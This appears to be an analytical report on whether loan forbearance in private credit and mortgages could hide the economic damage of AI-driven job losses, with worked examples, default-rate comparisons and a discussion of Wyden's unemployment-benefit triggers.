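Payment in kind means the borrower adds interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. For example, a software company that borrows $100 million at 10 percent and then loses customers to AI might persuade its lender to accept payment in kind for three years.

| Year | Debt at start ($ million) | Interest added | Debt at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 110.0 |
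| 2 | 110.0 | 11.0 | 121.0 |
| 3 | 121.0 | 12.1 | 133.1 |

The company has not missed a payment, and the lender may have reported $33.1 million of income without receiving any cash. When cash payments resume, the company owes $13.3 million a year in interest, a third more than the amount it could not afford before. If the company was worth $250 million at the start, its debt has grown from 40 to 53 percent of that value. If AI has also cut the company's value by 30 percent, the debt is now 76 percent of what the company is worth.

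Some loans allow payment in kind from the start, often to leave a growing company with more cash to invest. Payment in kind is forbearance only when the lender grants it because the borrower is in trouble. The FSB cites a study of US loans in which borrowers who began deferring interest partway through a loan were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late on a payment in the next quarter. The usual rate is 3 percent.

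A lender can also extend a loan's maturity, the date by which the borrower must repay it. The cybersecurity company Sophos's talks with private lenders about refinancing its debt in 2026 fell through. Its existing lenders then extended the maturities of loans of $1.66 billion and €450 million, according to Vukelj. Healthy companies also agree to extensions, so an extension isn't proof of distress, but it postpones the point at which a borrower must find someone willing to lend to it again.

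In a distressed exchange, the lender accepts something worth less than the original debt because the borrower would probably default otherwise. It might swap a $100 million loan for a $60 million loan and a share of the company. Credit rating agencies generally count this as a default even if the borrower never misses a payment.

### Which default rate?

Lincoln International, an advisory firm that values loans for private credit funds, publishes a "shadow default rate", the share of loans that began without payment in kind but now have some. Lincoln treats these as loans that might have defaulted if the lender had insisted on cash. *The Lincoln Private Market Index Ends the Year with its Slowest Quarter* reports that 11 percent of loans had payment in kind in late 2025. In 58 percent of those, the borrower started using it only after the loan was made, which gives a shadow default rate of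 6.4 percent, up from 2.5 percent in late 2021.

These borrowers seem to be in trouble. Their debt had risen from 39 to 76 percent of their companies' value, much like that of the borrower in the example. But Tzanetos puts the share of private credit borrowers that had missed payments at around 2 percent.

The difference between the two rates doesn't measure hidden defaults, because Lincoln counts a loan even if the borrower defers only a small part of the interest, and some of those borrowers would have paid in full if they couldn't defer. Lincoln's rate also covers every loan with deferred interest at a given moment, while most default rates count new defaults over a year.

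Other firms' figures vary just as widely. A Moody's analysis puts the private credit default rate at 1.6 percent without distressed exchanges and 4.7 percent with them (Alternative Credit Investor, *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress*). The rating agency Fitch counts deferred interest and extensions as defaults when the borrower is in distress. Its default rate reached a record 6.3 percent in the year to August 2026 (Noto 2026, *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*). Only 8 percent of those defaults were missed payments, so counting only missed payments would have given a rate below 1 percent.

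The investment bank Houlihan Lokey counts both missed payments and broken covenants in its default rate. Noto (2026), in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*, reports that this rate rose from 2.5 to 3.7 percent of borrowers in the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely because of broken covenants, which often end in a waiver rather than a loss. The table also includes second-quarter figures from Lincoln International's *The Lincoln Private Market Index*.

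| Measure | What it counts | Rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, narrow | Defaults other than distressed exchanges | 1.6 |
| Moody's, broad | All defaults, including distressed exchanges | 4.7 |
| Lincoln, covenant defaults, Q2 2026 | Broken covenants, weighted by loan size | 2.7 |
| Lincoln, shadow defaults, Q2 2026 | Interest deferred only after the loan began | 6.2 |
| Houlihan Lokey, Q3 2026 | Missed payments and broken covenants | 3.7 |
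| Fitch, year to August 2026 | Missed payments, and deferrals or extensions under distress | 6.3 |

The narrowest measure makes private credit look much healthier than it is. But the broader figures are also public, so this forbearance is less hidden than evergreening was in Japan.

Deferral also distorts some measures of whether borrowers can afford their debts. During 2025, borrowers' average earnings rose from 1.1 to 1.3 times their interest and other fixed payments. Lincoln International warns that this rise may be partly due to more borrowers deferring interest, which would reduce their payments.

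### How often a restructured borrower fails again

David Hamilton of Moody's studied 1,173 borrowers in records going back to 1979. More than a third of distressed restructurings ended in an outright default or another restructuring. More than 70 percent of those outright defaults came within two years of the restructuring.

Most restructurings therefore worked, at least in the sense that nothing worse followed. Irish banks had less success with easier terms, though the two studies measure different things. The Moody's record may also make the current deferrals look more promising than they are. According to Alternative Credit Investor, Hamilton believes many recent restructurings held up because lenders expected interest rates to fall and borrowers could still refinance. Waiting is less likely to help a software company whose customers have left for good.

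Lenders sometimes stop waiting for payment and take over the company. In the first half of 2026, they took control of companies that owed $22.3 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025 and more than in 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. Such takeovers can show distress that the default rate had missed.

### How much of the distress is due to AI?

The timing suggests that AI did not cause most of the payment deferrals. Lincoln's shadow default rate had already reached 6.1 percent by the third quarter of 2025, before the sharp fall in software shares. It was 6.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so it barely changed during the months when investors worried most about AI.

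Higher interest rates explain more. According to Lincoln International, the yield on direct loans peaked at 11.8 percent in the third quarter of 2023. At that rate, a company that owed five times its annual earnings would have spent 59 percent of those earnings on interest. Yields had fallen to 9.5 percent by the end of 2025, but the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time since 2023. A Fitch executive blamed the record default rate on uncertainty about interest rates and inflation, which made it harder for owners to sell troubled companies before their loans came due (杨, in *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*).

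Many borrowers had also taken on too much debt when company prices were high. About 70 percent of the debt in the 2026 takeovers came from buyouts in 2021 and 2022. Tzanetos reports that software companies then sold for up to 60 times their earnings, compared with about 18 times now. AI may explain part of that fall, but buyers who paid 60 times earnings would have been vulnerable even without it.

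Fitch's figures suggest that AI is not the main cause, since software companies are defaulting less than those in any other major sector. Their default rate was 0.6 percent in the year to August 2026, down from 2.0 percent a year earlier. The rate in health care was 9.9 percent. A Houlihan Lokey executive told Noto that health-care borrowers' businesses were generally not shrinking, but their debts had grown faster than their earnings as they bought other companies.

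Lenders' own valuations are less favorable to software. *Stress in Private Credit Is Broader than Tech* (2026), by the data firm MSCI, counts loans that fund managers valued at less than 80 cents on the dollar, a common sign of distress. The share of such loans among technology borrowers reached a five-year high of 6.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then eased. Health care was higher, at 7.0 percent by the end of the year. Technology borrowers' troubles were building before the AI scare of early 2026, which suggests they had other causes too.

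Software borrowers' revenue was still growing at 6.8 percent a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lincoln International. A second BIS study, *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), concluded in July that uncertainty about AI had not yet affected software loans. So far, then, AI has done little damage in this sector that forbearance could hide.

That could change with little early sign in the default figures. Software companies with revenue covenants can lose money for some time without breaking them, and lenders that extend a loan put off finding out whether anyone would refinance it. A Lincoln executive told Octus, a credit news service, that the first fallback for a troubled borrower is to convert some cash interest to payment in kind. So if AI did start to cut software companies' revenue, the first sign would probably be more deferred interest rather than more missed payments.

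By August 2026 many lenders were restricting payment in kind in new deals, partly because they feared shadow defaults, according to Lincoln International's *Private Credit Firms Clamp Down on Loan Sweeteners* (2026). Borrowers under these terms would have less room to hide a fall in revenue.

### Share prices fell while loan values barely moved

Investors reacted to the threat from AI long before defaults rose. Software companies' shares fell almost 30 percent between October 2025 and February 2026. Business development companies, or BDCs, are American funds that lend to private companies and disclose their loans every quarter. Many are listed, and their shares fell about 10 percent on average over the same months. The BIS economists found that BDCs with many software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with few.

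Yet Lincoln International still valued private loans at an average of 99.0 percent of face value at the end of 2025, only 0.1 points lower than three months before. These loans rarely trade, so a manager or an outside firm estimates each loan's value, usually once a quarter, by forecasting the borrower's payments. That leaves room for judgment, and the FSB notes that managers may delay or spread out losses to make their funds look steadier. Japanese banks had a stronger reason to wait because they also had to meet capital minimums.

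The gap between a fund's share price and the reported value of its assets after debts roughly shows how much investors disagree with the valuations. In early 2026 an index of listed BDCs traded about 17 percent below that reported value. For a fund that borrows, the implied discount on its loans is smaller. If a fund reports $200 million of loans and owes $100 million, a 17 percent discount puts its shares at $83 million. Investors are then in effect valuing the loans at $183 million, 8.5 percent below the reported figure.

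This discount is an imperfect measure of expected defaults, because investors also dislike high fees and the prospect of smaller dividends. Lincoln suggested that falling interest rates explained part of their pessimism, since most private loans pay a floating rate. But the shares reacted within months to a threat that had not yet appeared in defaults or average loan values.

The share prices may not have isolated the risk from AI. The July BIS study found that neither BDCs nor their shareholders had priced software exposure differently from other lending, although the March study had found worse returns at software-heavy lenders. The later result may reflect a longer period or a different method. Private credit funds also finance data centers, so their shares could fall because AI was replacing software or because AI was earning too little to pay for its own infrastructure. A government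 could not use a lender's share price to determine how AI was affecting workers.

Withdrawal requests are even harder to interpret. Investors in Blue Owl's technology-focused funds asked to redeem 40.7 percent of their shares, although only 0.6 percent of the loans had stopped accruing interest, according to Tzanetos. Investors may have foreseen losses that the managers had not yet reported, or feared that others would leave first, since many such funds limit withdrawals to 5 percent a quarter.

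Loans to the most indebted software companies did lose value. By mid-2026, Lincoln International valued software loans at 99.0 percent of face value if the debt was less than 35 percent of the company's value, but at 87.1 percent if it was more than half. The average for all loans therefore understated how far the riskiest ones had been marked down.

In another warning sign, software's share of the money lent to private-equity-owned companies through direct loans fell from 27 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026 up to early October. Vukelj reports that most software deals in 2026 were refinancings and extensions by existing lenders, and that new lenders were hard to attract. Lenders were thus reluctant to make new loans of the kind they still carried on their books at close to face value, though they might also have wanted to avoid holding too much software debt.

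### Can lenders absorb the losses?

The rating agency KBRA calls the risks that AI poses to software borrowers "diffuse and manageable". It expects a modest rise in defaults among companies exposed to AI that must refinance soon, but thinks most borrowers have time to adapt. It also expects the lenders it rates to absorb any losses without widespread downgrades. KBRA's business depends partly on those lenders, so it is not neutral, but others have reached similar conclusions.

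Lincoln calculated that, on a five-year loan, a typical fund that had borrowed half its money could lose 9 percent of the principal before its investors earned nothing. A fund would lose that much if 12 percent of its loans defaulted and it recovered a quarter of what those borrowers owed. Morgan Stanley projected that the default rate on direct loans could reach 8 percent a year as AI added to borrowers' existing debt problems, and called this "significant but not systemic". Brian Garfield of Lincoln said that lower interest income mattered more to investors' returns than a 6 percent default rate (Edwards, 2026, *In the $3 trillion private credit market, the ‘shadow default’ rate*).

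These reassurances concern investors and the financial system. A software company could lay off half its staff to keep paying interest, and its lender would lose nothing. Low losses on software loans would therefore be weak evidence that AI was doing little harm to employment.

The forecasts also depend on the same loan values that investors distrust. If a lender overstates what it could recover from a failing software company, it will also underestimate its losses. Software companies have few buildings or machines to sell, and customers who have switched to AI may not return under a new owner.

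### Regulators ask for better data

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, attributed the withdrawals to concern about the quality of funds' assets. It called the risks from further withdrawals "limited and manageable", according to Bloomberg's *Fed Sees Private Credit Redemptions as ‘Manageable’ Risks* (2026), but warned that such withdrawals could make it harder for riskier companies to borrow.

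The FSB's report, also published in May, asked regulators to agree on definitions and collect better data. Many regulators cannot identify private credit funds in their own reporting systems. BDCs in the United States publish their loans, but even they had labeled at least 250 software loans, worth more than $9 billion, as loans to other industries.

The FSB proposed a core list of figures for regulators to track, including default rates and the share of borrowers that spend more cash than they bring in. The list doesn't include payment in kind, although its report describes it as a possible sign of weakening credit. Unless regulators define default broadly, they could collect every figure on the list and still miss many of the borrowers counted in Lincoln's shadow default rate.

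PwC's *FSB turns spotlight on private credit interconnections* (2026) notes that the FSB did not propose new rules. It also mentions a Bank of England exercise that examines how private markets would respond to a shock.

Lenders knew of the wider distress when they agreed to each deferral. Lincoln's figures had made the increase since 2021 public by February 2026, and regulators were asking for better data three months later. No law appears to have changed in response. Even lenders have yet to see losses caused by AI, because software companies' revenue has not yet fallen.

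## Laid-off professionals with mortgages: relief in an AI labor shock

AI has not yet caused mass layoffs among American professionals. If it did, some of the damage would show up late in foreclosure figures even without a new law, because US lenders already let many laid-off borrowers pause their mortgage payments for up to a year.

### The job market in early December 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, which Rainey attributes to people leaving the labor force. Berger (2026) argues in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labor force is probably not shrinking and that one soft month means little. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, less than inflation.

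Layoffs are rare. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. More than half of that drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92 percent, so the private sector improved less than the 41 percent drop implies. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than a year earlier.

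Employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of this year's job cuts, or about 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The monthly number is erratic, jumping from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, when consumer goods companies and insurers began citing AI. Procter & Gamble, one of them, plans to shrink its product supply workforce by 2030, so some of the announced cuts may be years away. The count also relies on employers' stated reasons, and a company may prefer citing AI to admitting that sales are weak.

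### AI seems to reduce hiring more than it increases layoffs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The gap narrows when the economists control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI, so they call their findings early indicators, not causal estimates.

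Using household survey data, however, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both results could be right if graduates who cannot get work in exposed occupations find it elsewhere.

The United States also has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, according to research described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

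*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because workers there are taking longer to find jobs, not because more of them are losing their jobs. The longer search is the most worrying finding for someone with a mortgage, because a payment pause that once covered a typical job search may now be too short.

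Mortgage defaults would currently reveal little about AI's effect on jobs, even if borrowers couldn't pause payments, because the clearest employment losses so far are among people in their early twenties, few of whom own homes. Defaults would become more informative if employers began laying off experienced staff.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027, and one of them estimates that it could eventually displace up to 9 percent. In the past, routine jobs such as clerical work disappeared mainly during recessions, when employers were already cutting staff. If AI follows that pattern, low layoffs in a growing economy offer limited reassurance.

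### CitriniResearch's scenario for 2028

In February 2026 the investment research firm CitriniResearch published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, written as a memo from June 2028. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, US unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and share prices fall 38 percent from their peak.

The scenario depends on a loop in which companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so other companies sell less and cut their own staff. In an ordinary recession, falling demand eventually discourages investment, but here companies buy AI to reduce their costs, so they keep buying it as sales fall. Losses on loans to software companies then spread to life insurers, which have invested their customers' savings in those loans.

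Mortgages come under pressure last. The borrowers have excellent credit scores and made 20 percent down payments, and their lenders checked their incomes. CitriniResearch gives the example of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year, lost the job and now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. It contrasts these borrowers with those of 2008, many of whom could not afford their loans from the start.

At first these households keep paying their mortgages by draining their savings, borrowing against their homes and withdrawing retirement money. Late payments then rise in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin while the national average stays normal. By June 2028 San Francisco house prices have fallen 11 percent in a year, and lenders fear a mortgage crisis that has not yet happened. Congress is debating payments to displaced workers, and federal tax receipts are 12 percent below forecast.

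The scenario begins with layoffs in early 2026, but layoffs stayed historically low in that period. Unemployment does not rise sharply in the scenario until 2027, so the current rate of 4 percent is not strong evidence against the later stages.

### Objections to the scenario

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Companies usually adopt a new technology slowly at first, even when it is improving fast. Automating most office work would also require far more computing power. If that made computing more expensive than workers for some tasks, employers would stop replacing workers on those tasks.

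Citadel objects that higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, and that somebody spends or invests those profits. Total demand would collapse only if wages fell dramatically and the owners of AI left most of their gains unspent.

This is a good argument against the loop, but it is less reassuring about mortgage borrowers. A shareholder who spends AI profits on a holiday keeps demand up but doesn't help the product manager pay the mortgage. Lichtenberg also describes what economists call Engels' pause, a period of early British industrialization when output per person grew but wages stagnated. National income could therefore keep growing while many professionals fell behind on their loans.

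The government might also respond more forcefully than CitriniResearch assumes. Congress approved huge support for households within weeks in 2020, and unemployment above 10 percent would put it under great pressure to do so again. CitriniResearch argues that voters and lenders accepted the pandemic deficits because they expected them to be temporary, whereas displaced workers might need help for years. That is a reason to doubt how long support would last, but Congress could still approve it at first. A large rescue would probably include mortgage relief, which would reduce the chance of the collapse but make masking more likely.

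### What a laid-off borrower can already get

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac count unemployment as a hardship that can justify forbearance. A servicer can usually grant a pause of up to six months and extend it to twelve. Borrowers can no longer demand a pause just by saying they are in difficulty, as they could under the pandemic law.

When the pause ends, a borrower who can resume the normal payment but is two to six months behind may qualify for a deferral under rules from 2023. The servicer moves the missed payments into an interest-free balance, due when the borrower sells the house, refinances or reaches the end of the loan. Someone who has missed a year of payments is too far behind for a deferral and will probably need a modification, which permanently changes the loan. The standard modification is meant to cut the monthly payment by a fifth, mostly by extending the loan to as long as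 40 years and sometimes by lowering the interest rate.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to many buyers with small down payments, can cover missed payments with a second, interest-free loan that the borrower repays later. Since February 2026 it has generally allowed one such permanent fix every 24 months, so a borrower who loses a second job soon after the first may get no further help. Private lenders set their own terms for the loans they keep on their books, which include many of the largest mortgages.

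During the pandemic, servicers were banned from reporting paused loans as late, but that ban expired in 2023. Servicers can now report missed payments to the credit bureaus even when they agreed to the pause, and those working for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally do. A pause today therefore delays foreclosure without hiding most late payments. A deferral hides more, because it makes the loan current again even though the borrower has repaid none of the missed amount.

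Regulators could go further without Congress. On 18 March 2020, nine days before the pandemic relief law was signed, the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ordered them to suspend foreclosures. The agency could presumably change their credit reporting rules too.

No government appears to have proposed a broader mortgage pause for people who lose jobs to AI. Proposals have focused on work and income. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education.

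### A $15,000 salary and a $4,500 mortgage

A hypothetical household has one earner, who makes $180,000 a year like CitriniResearch's product manager, or $15,000 a month before tax. Its mortgage payment is $4,500 a month, or 30 percent of that pay. Ignoring property tax and insurance, that payment would cover a new 30-year loan of about $712,000 at 6.5 percent interest. This is below the 2026 limit of $832,750 for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy in most of the country.

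The earner loses their job, and the servicer grants a 12-month pause that defers $54,000 in payments. When the pause ends, the household owes about $758,000, compared with about $704,000 if it had kept paying.

The borrower's next job almost entirely determines whether the pause has solved the problem. The table compares four outcomes, with and without a standard modification that cuts the payment by a fifth, to $3,600.

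| New pay as a share of old | Monthly pay | Original payment as a share of new pay | Modified payment as a share of new pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $15,000 | 30 percent | 24 percent |
| 75 percent | $11,250 | 40 percent | 32 percent |
| 60 percent | $9,000 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 25 percent | $3,750 | 120 percent | 96 percent |

At the old salary, the household can resume payments and deal with the arrears. At three-quarters of that salary, a modification brings the payment close to its old share of income. At 60 percent of the old salary, the household would still spend 40 percent of its gross pay on the mortgage. To lower that share to 30 percent, the lender would have to stretch the loan to 40 years and cut the interest rate from 6.5 percent to about 3 percent. In the last row, which matches the product manager who became a driver, no ordinary relief would be enough.

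The pause also makes it harder to sell the house. If the household had bought it for $890,000 and prices then fell 11 percent, a sale would raise about $745,000 after selling costs of 6 percent. That would have paid off the $712,000 loan before the pause and left about $33,000, but after the pause it would fall about $13,000 short of the debt. For a borrower whose pay will not recover, selling early may be better than accepting a year of relief, though few people can know in the month they are laid off whether their pay will recover.

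### Do displaced workers regain their old pay?

On average, long-serving workers who lose their jobs do not fully recover their earnings. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that experienced workers who left shrinking firms were still earning about 25 percent less six years later. The second row of the table covers this case, where existing relief roughly works.

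Layoffs reduce lifetime earnings more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost lifetime earnings worth 1.4 years of their previous pay if unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone earning $180,000, those losses are about $250,000 and $500,000. A pause that defers $54,000 in payments is small compared with either loss, and the borrower still has to repay that money.

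These studies covered layoffs long before generative AI, and many of the Pennsylvania workers came from manufacturing. Office workers may find it easier to change industries, but they may lose more if AI has also reduced demand for their skills at every other employer, since a laid-off steelworker could hope to find work that the steel industry's decline had not affected.

Lower pay leads to default mainly when a household runs out of cash. Ganong and Noel found that nearly all underwater defaults involve some misfortune, such as a loss of income. In 2019 the JPMorgan Chase Institute reported that borrowers with less than one mortgage payment in savings after buying their home were about five times as likely to default as those with three or four, and that having cash mattered more than having a lot of home equity.

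In an earlier study of mortgages modified after the 2008 crisis, Ganong and Noel found that lowering monthly payments reduced defaults, but cutting underwater borrowers' debt without lowering their payments did not. A pause lowers the payment to zero, so it should be very effective at preventing defaults while it lasts.

### If 400,000 borrowers paused

If 400,000 laid-off borrowers paused their mortgages, that would be 0.8 percent of the roughly 50 million home mortgages in the United States. Counting all of them as late would raise the Mortgage Bankers Association's delinquency rate from 4.42 percent to about 5.2 percent, assuming none was already behind. If each deferred $54,000 over a year, the total would be $21.6 billion, compared with the $31 billion of mortgage payments that Americans skipped in the first 14 months of the pandemic.

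This would take 2 million layoffs if half of laid-off professionals had a mortgage and 40 percent of those paused it. Both proportions are guesses, meant to give a sense of scale. All the job cuts that employers have attributed to AI in 2026 would add less than 0.3 points to the delinquency rate, even if every worker who lost a job had a mortgage and stopped paying it. Unemployment of 10.2 percent would mean about 10 million more people out of work than now. With the same proportions, 2 million of them would pause a mortgage, adding about 4 points.

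A national rise of 0.8 points would be easy to blame on something else, such as a change in FHA rules, but the rise would be harder to dismiss in the places where technology and finance workers live. If half of the 400,000 loans were in areas with a tenth of the country's mortgages, the local rate would rise by 4 points and the rate elsewhere by less than half a point. A government trying to detect an AI labor shock through mortgages would therefore do better to watch particular cities than the national average.

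### Savings hide the damage first

Even without forbearance, laid-off professionals can use their savings to keep paying their mortgages for months, which can conceal the layoff from their lenders. Suppose the earner in the example household loses their job on 1 January 2027. The household has $60,000 in savings, receives $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits for six months and spends $5,000 a month on top of the mortgage. Its savings fall by $7,500 a month through June and by $9,500 in July. That leaves $5,500 in August, so the household misses its first mortgage payment.

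The Mortgage Bankers Association would include that loan in its end-of-September survey, published in November, more than ten months after the layoff. It would first count the loan as 90 days late in figures published around February 2028. If the servicer agreed in August to a 12-month pause, foreclosure could not begin until about August 2028.

A laid-off professional's claim for unemployment benefits would normally appear in national figures within two weeks. Severance pay can delay a claim in some states, but rarely for as long as savings delay a mortgage default.

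CitriniResearch assumes a similar lag of two or three quarters, during which high earners keep up appearances. It suggests looking during that time for increases in credit card debt, borrowing against houses and withdrawals from retirement accounts. These figures are noisy, because people also borrow against a house to renovate it, but they would rise before mortgage defaults did.

### Which figures would go dark

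The effect of a pause depends on whether the government keeps today's rules or copies those of 2020.

| Figure | Today's relief | A moratorium like that of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Late mortgages in credit files | Mostly visible until a deferral or modification | Mostly hidden |
| Late mortgages in the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey | Visible until a deferral or modification | Visible, if it again counts paused loans as late |
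| Foreclosures | Delayed by a year or more | Delayed until the moratorium ends |
| Jobless claims and payrolls | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Income and payroll tax receipts | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The data in the last two rows would make it very hard to hide mass layoffs. They would be less useful if AI continued to affect employment mainly by reducing hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so claims can stay at record lows while entry-level work disappears. Payroll growth would be weak, but a shrinking working-age population would also weaken it.

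Jobless claims and payrolls also don't show when people settle for worse work. Once the product manager starts driving for Uber, official statistics count them as employed, even though they have lost three-quarters of their income. Lower pay would reduce tax receipts, but a rising stock market could offset the loss because shareholders would owe more tax on their gains. Payroll tax receipts would be a better guide because they depend on earnings from work.

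A household's mortgage payments show whether its new income can support the commitments it made on its old one. The unemployment rate and total tax receipts don't show this, so the losses that a long pause in payments would hide most are those of people who had found work again at much lower pay.

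## Would hidden defaults delay AI policy?

A mortgage pause would probably not delay the main AI labor policies that members of Congress have proposed, because none of them starts when defaults rise. A job-retention scheme could delay several, because those depend on layoffs or on the unemployment rate. Pausing debt payments would matter more for laws that nobody has drafted yet, because it could reduce the pressure on politicians to write them.

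The argument that forbearance would delay AI policy has four premises:

1. Governments act on AI's economic effects only once the harm is visible.
2. Defaults and insolvencies are what make the harm visible.
3. Forbearance removes them from the figures.
4. No other figure takes their place.

All four held fairly well for the savings and loans, where Congress passed its main reform seven years after insiders knew of the losses. But those losses existed only in the accounts, so changing the accounting rules was enough to hide them. Accounting changes can't hide a layoff of 500 people from those workers and their families.

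### Does Congress wait for visible harm?

The political economist Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that every major US economic policy of the modern era came after the disruption it addressed. He expects a real backlash against AI only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI, though he admits the threshold is a guess. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point loss would have changed the result in 2024.

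Unemployment benefits fit this pattern. In recent downturns, Congress "scrambled" to create emergency programs because the regular system was too weak, according to the National Employment Law Project's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. The group campaigns for more generous benefits, but the existence of the emergency programs is well documented.

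Congress can act sooner when everyone expects the harm. It passed the pandemic relief law before mortgage defaults could have risen. If jobs are lost to AI slowly, there might never be a time when everyone expects the harm.

Members of Congress have at least started to prepare. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly to collect data or support training. It warns that Congress could waste money by overreacting or leave workers without help by preparing too little.

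### Do defaults make the harm visible?

Defaults influence politicians, as the 2008 votes on mortgage relief suggest, but voters have other ways to notice trouble. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who found that people judge the economy more by what happens to people like themselves than by national statistics. Neighbors can't see a paused mortgage the way they can see a foreclosure, but they would still hear about the layoff.

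Forbearance also removes only some defaults from the figures, since under today's US rules credit files would still show many paused mortgages as late.

New claims for unemployment benefits would still rise with mass layoffs, but they are a weaker signal than they seem. *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) reports that nearly 75 percent of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022. More than half of those who didn't apply thought they were ineligible. In the year to February 2026, the unemployment rate rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent, while new claims stayed between 200,000 and 250,000 a week. Workers with more education and higher pay are more likely to apply, so claims would probably track layoffs of professionals better than layoffs in general.

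### How Wyden's bill would decide when to pay

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts a policy when a published figure crosses a set level. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, released in draft on 23 October 2026, would use one to extend unemployment benefits. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The current standard is up to 26 weeks. Blake gave the bill long odds before the midterm elections, when Wyden's party lacked a Senate majority.

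The draft "builds on and expands" a bill Wyden introduced in 2025, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The earlier text, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), sets exact thresholds. It would add 13 weeks of benefits in a state if any of these conditions held:

- The state's unemployment rate, averaged over the latest three months, is at least 5.5 percent.
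- The national rate, averaged in the same way, is at least 5.5 percent.
- The national average is at least half a point above its lowest three-month average of the past year.

A separate trigger, based on the share of workers receiving benefits, would start at 5 percent. The extra weeks would rise to 26 when average unemployment reached 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. A rapid rise that also took the rate past 5.5 percent would add more weeks. The extra weeks would come on top of at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. The federal statistics bureau would have to announce each month whether the half-point condition held.

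The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) is probably similar in design to the 2025 bill. Its sections on triggers and extra weeks have the same titles, and its 8.5 percent threshold matches the 2025 bill's top tier. The total number of weeks may differ, because CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the new bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, while the 2025 bill would have allowed 78 or more.

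Either design would suit a lasting loss of jobs better than current law. A state must now pay 13 extra weeks of benefits if the share of covered workers claiming benefits is at least 5 percent and also at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years, according to the Hawaii Department of Labor. If that share rose to 6 percent and stayed there, the extra benefits would end by the third year, because the threshold would have risen to 7.2 percent. Wyden's 2025 bill drops the comparison with earlier years.

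### The same job losses with and without a job-retention scheme

Suppose unemployment stays at 4.0 percent through the end of 2027. AI then eliminates enough jobs to raise it by 0.5 points a month for ten months, to 9.0 percent in October 2028. If the government pays employers to keep three-fifths of these workers on the payroll, unemployment rises by 0.2 points a month and reaches 6.0 percent. The table applies the thresholds from Wyden's 2025 bill.

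| Threshold for three-month average unemployment | Reached without the scheme | Reached with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point above its low | February | April |
| 5.5 percent | April | September |
| 6.5 percent | June | Not reached |
| 7.5 percent | August | Not reached |
| 8.5 percent | October | Not reached |

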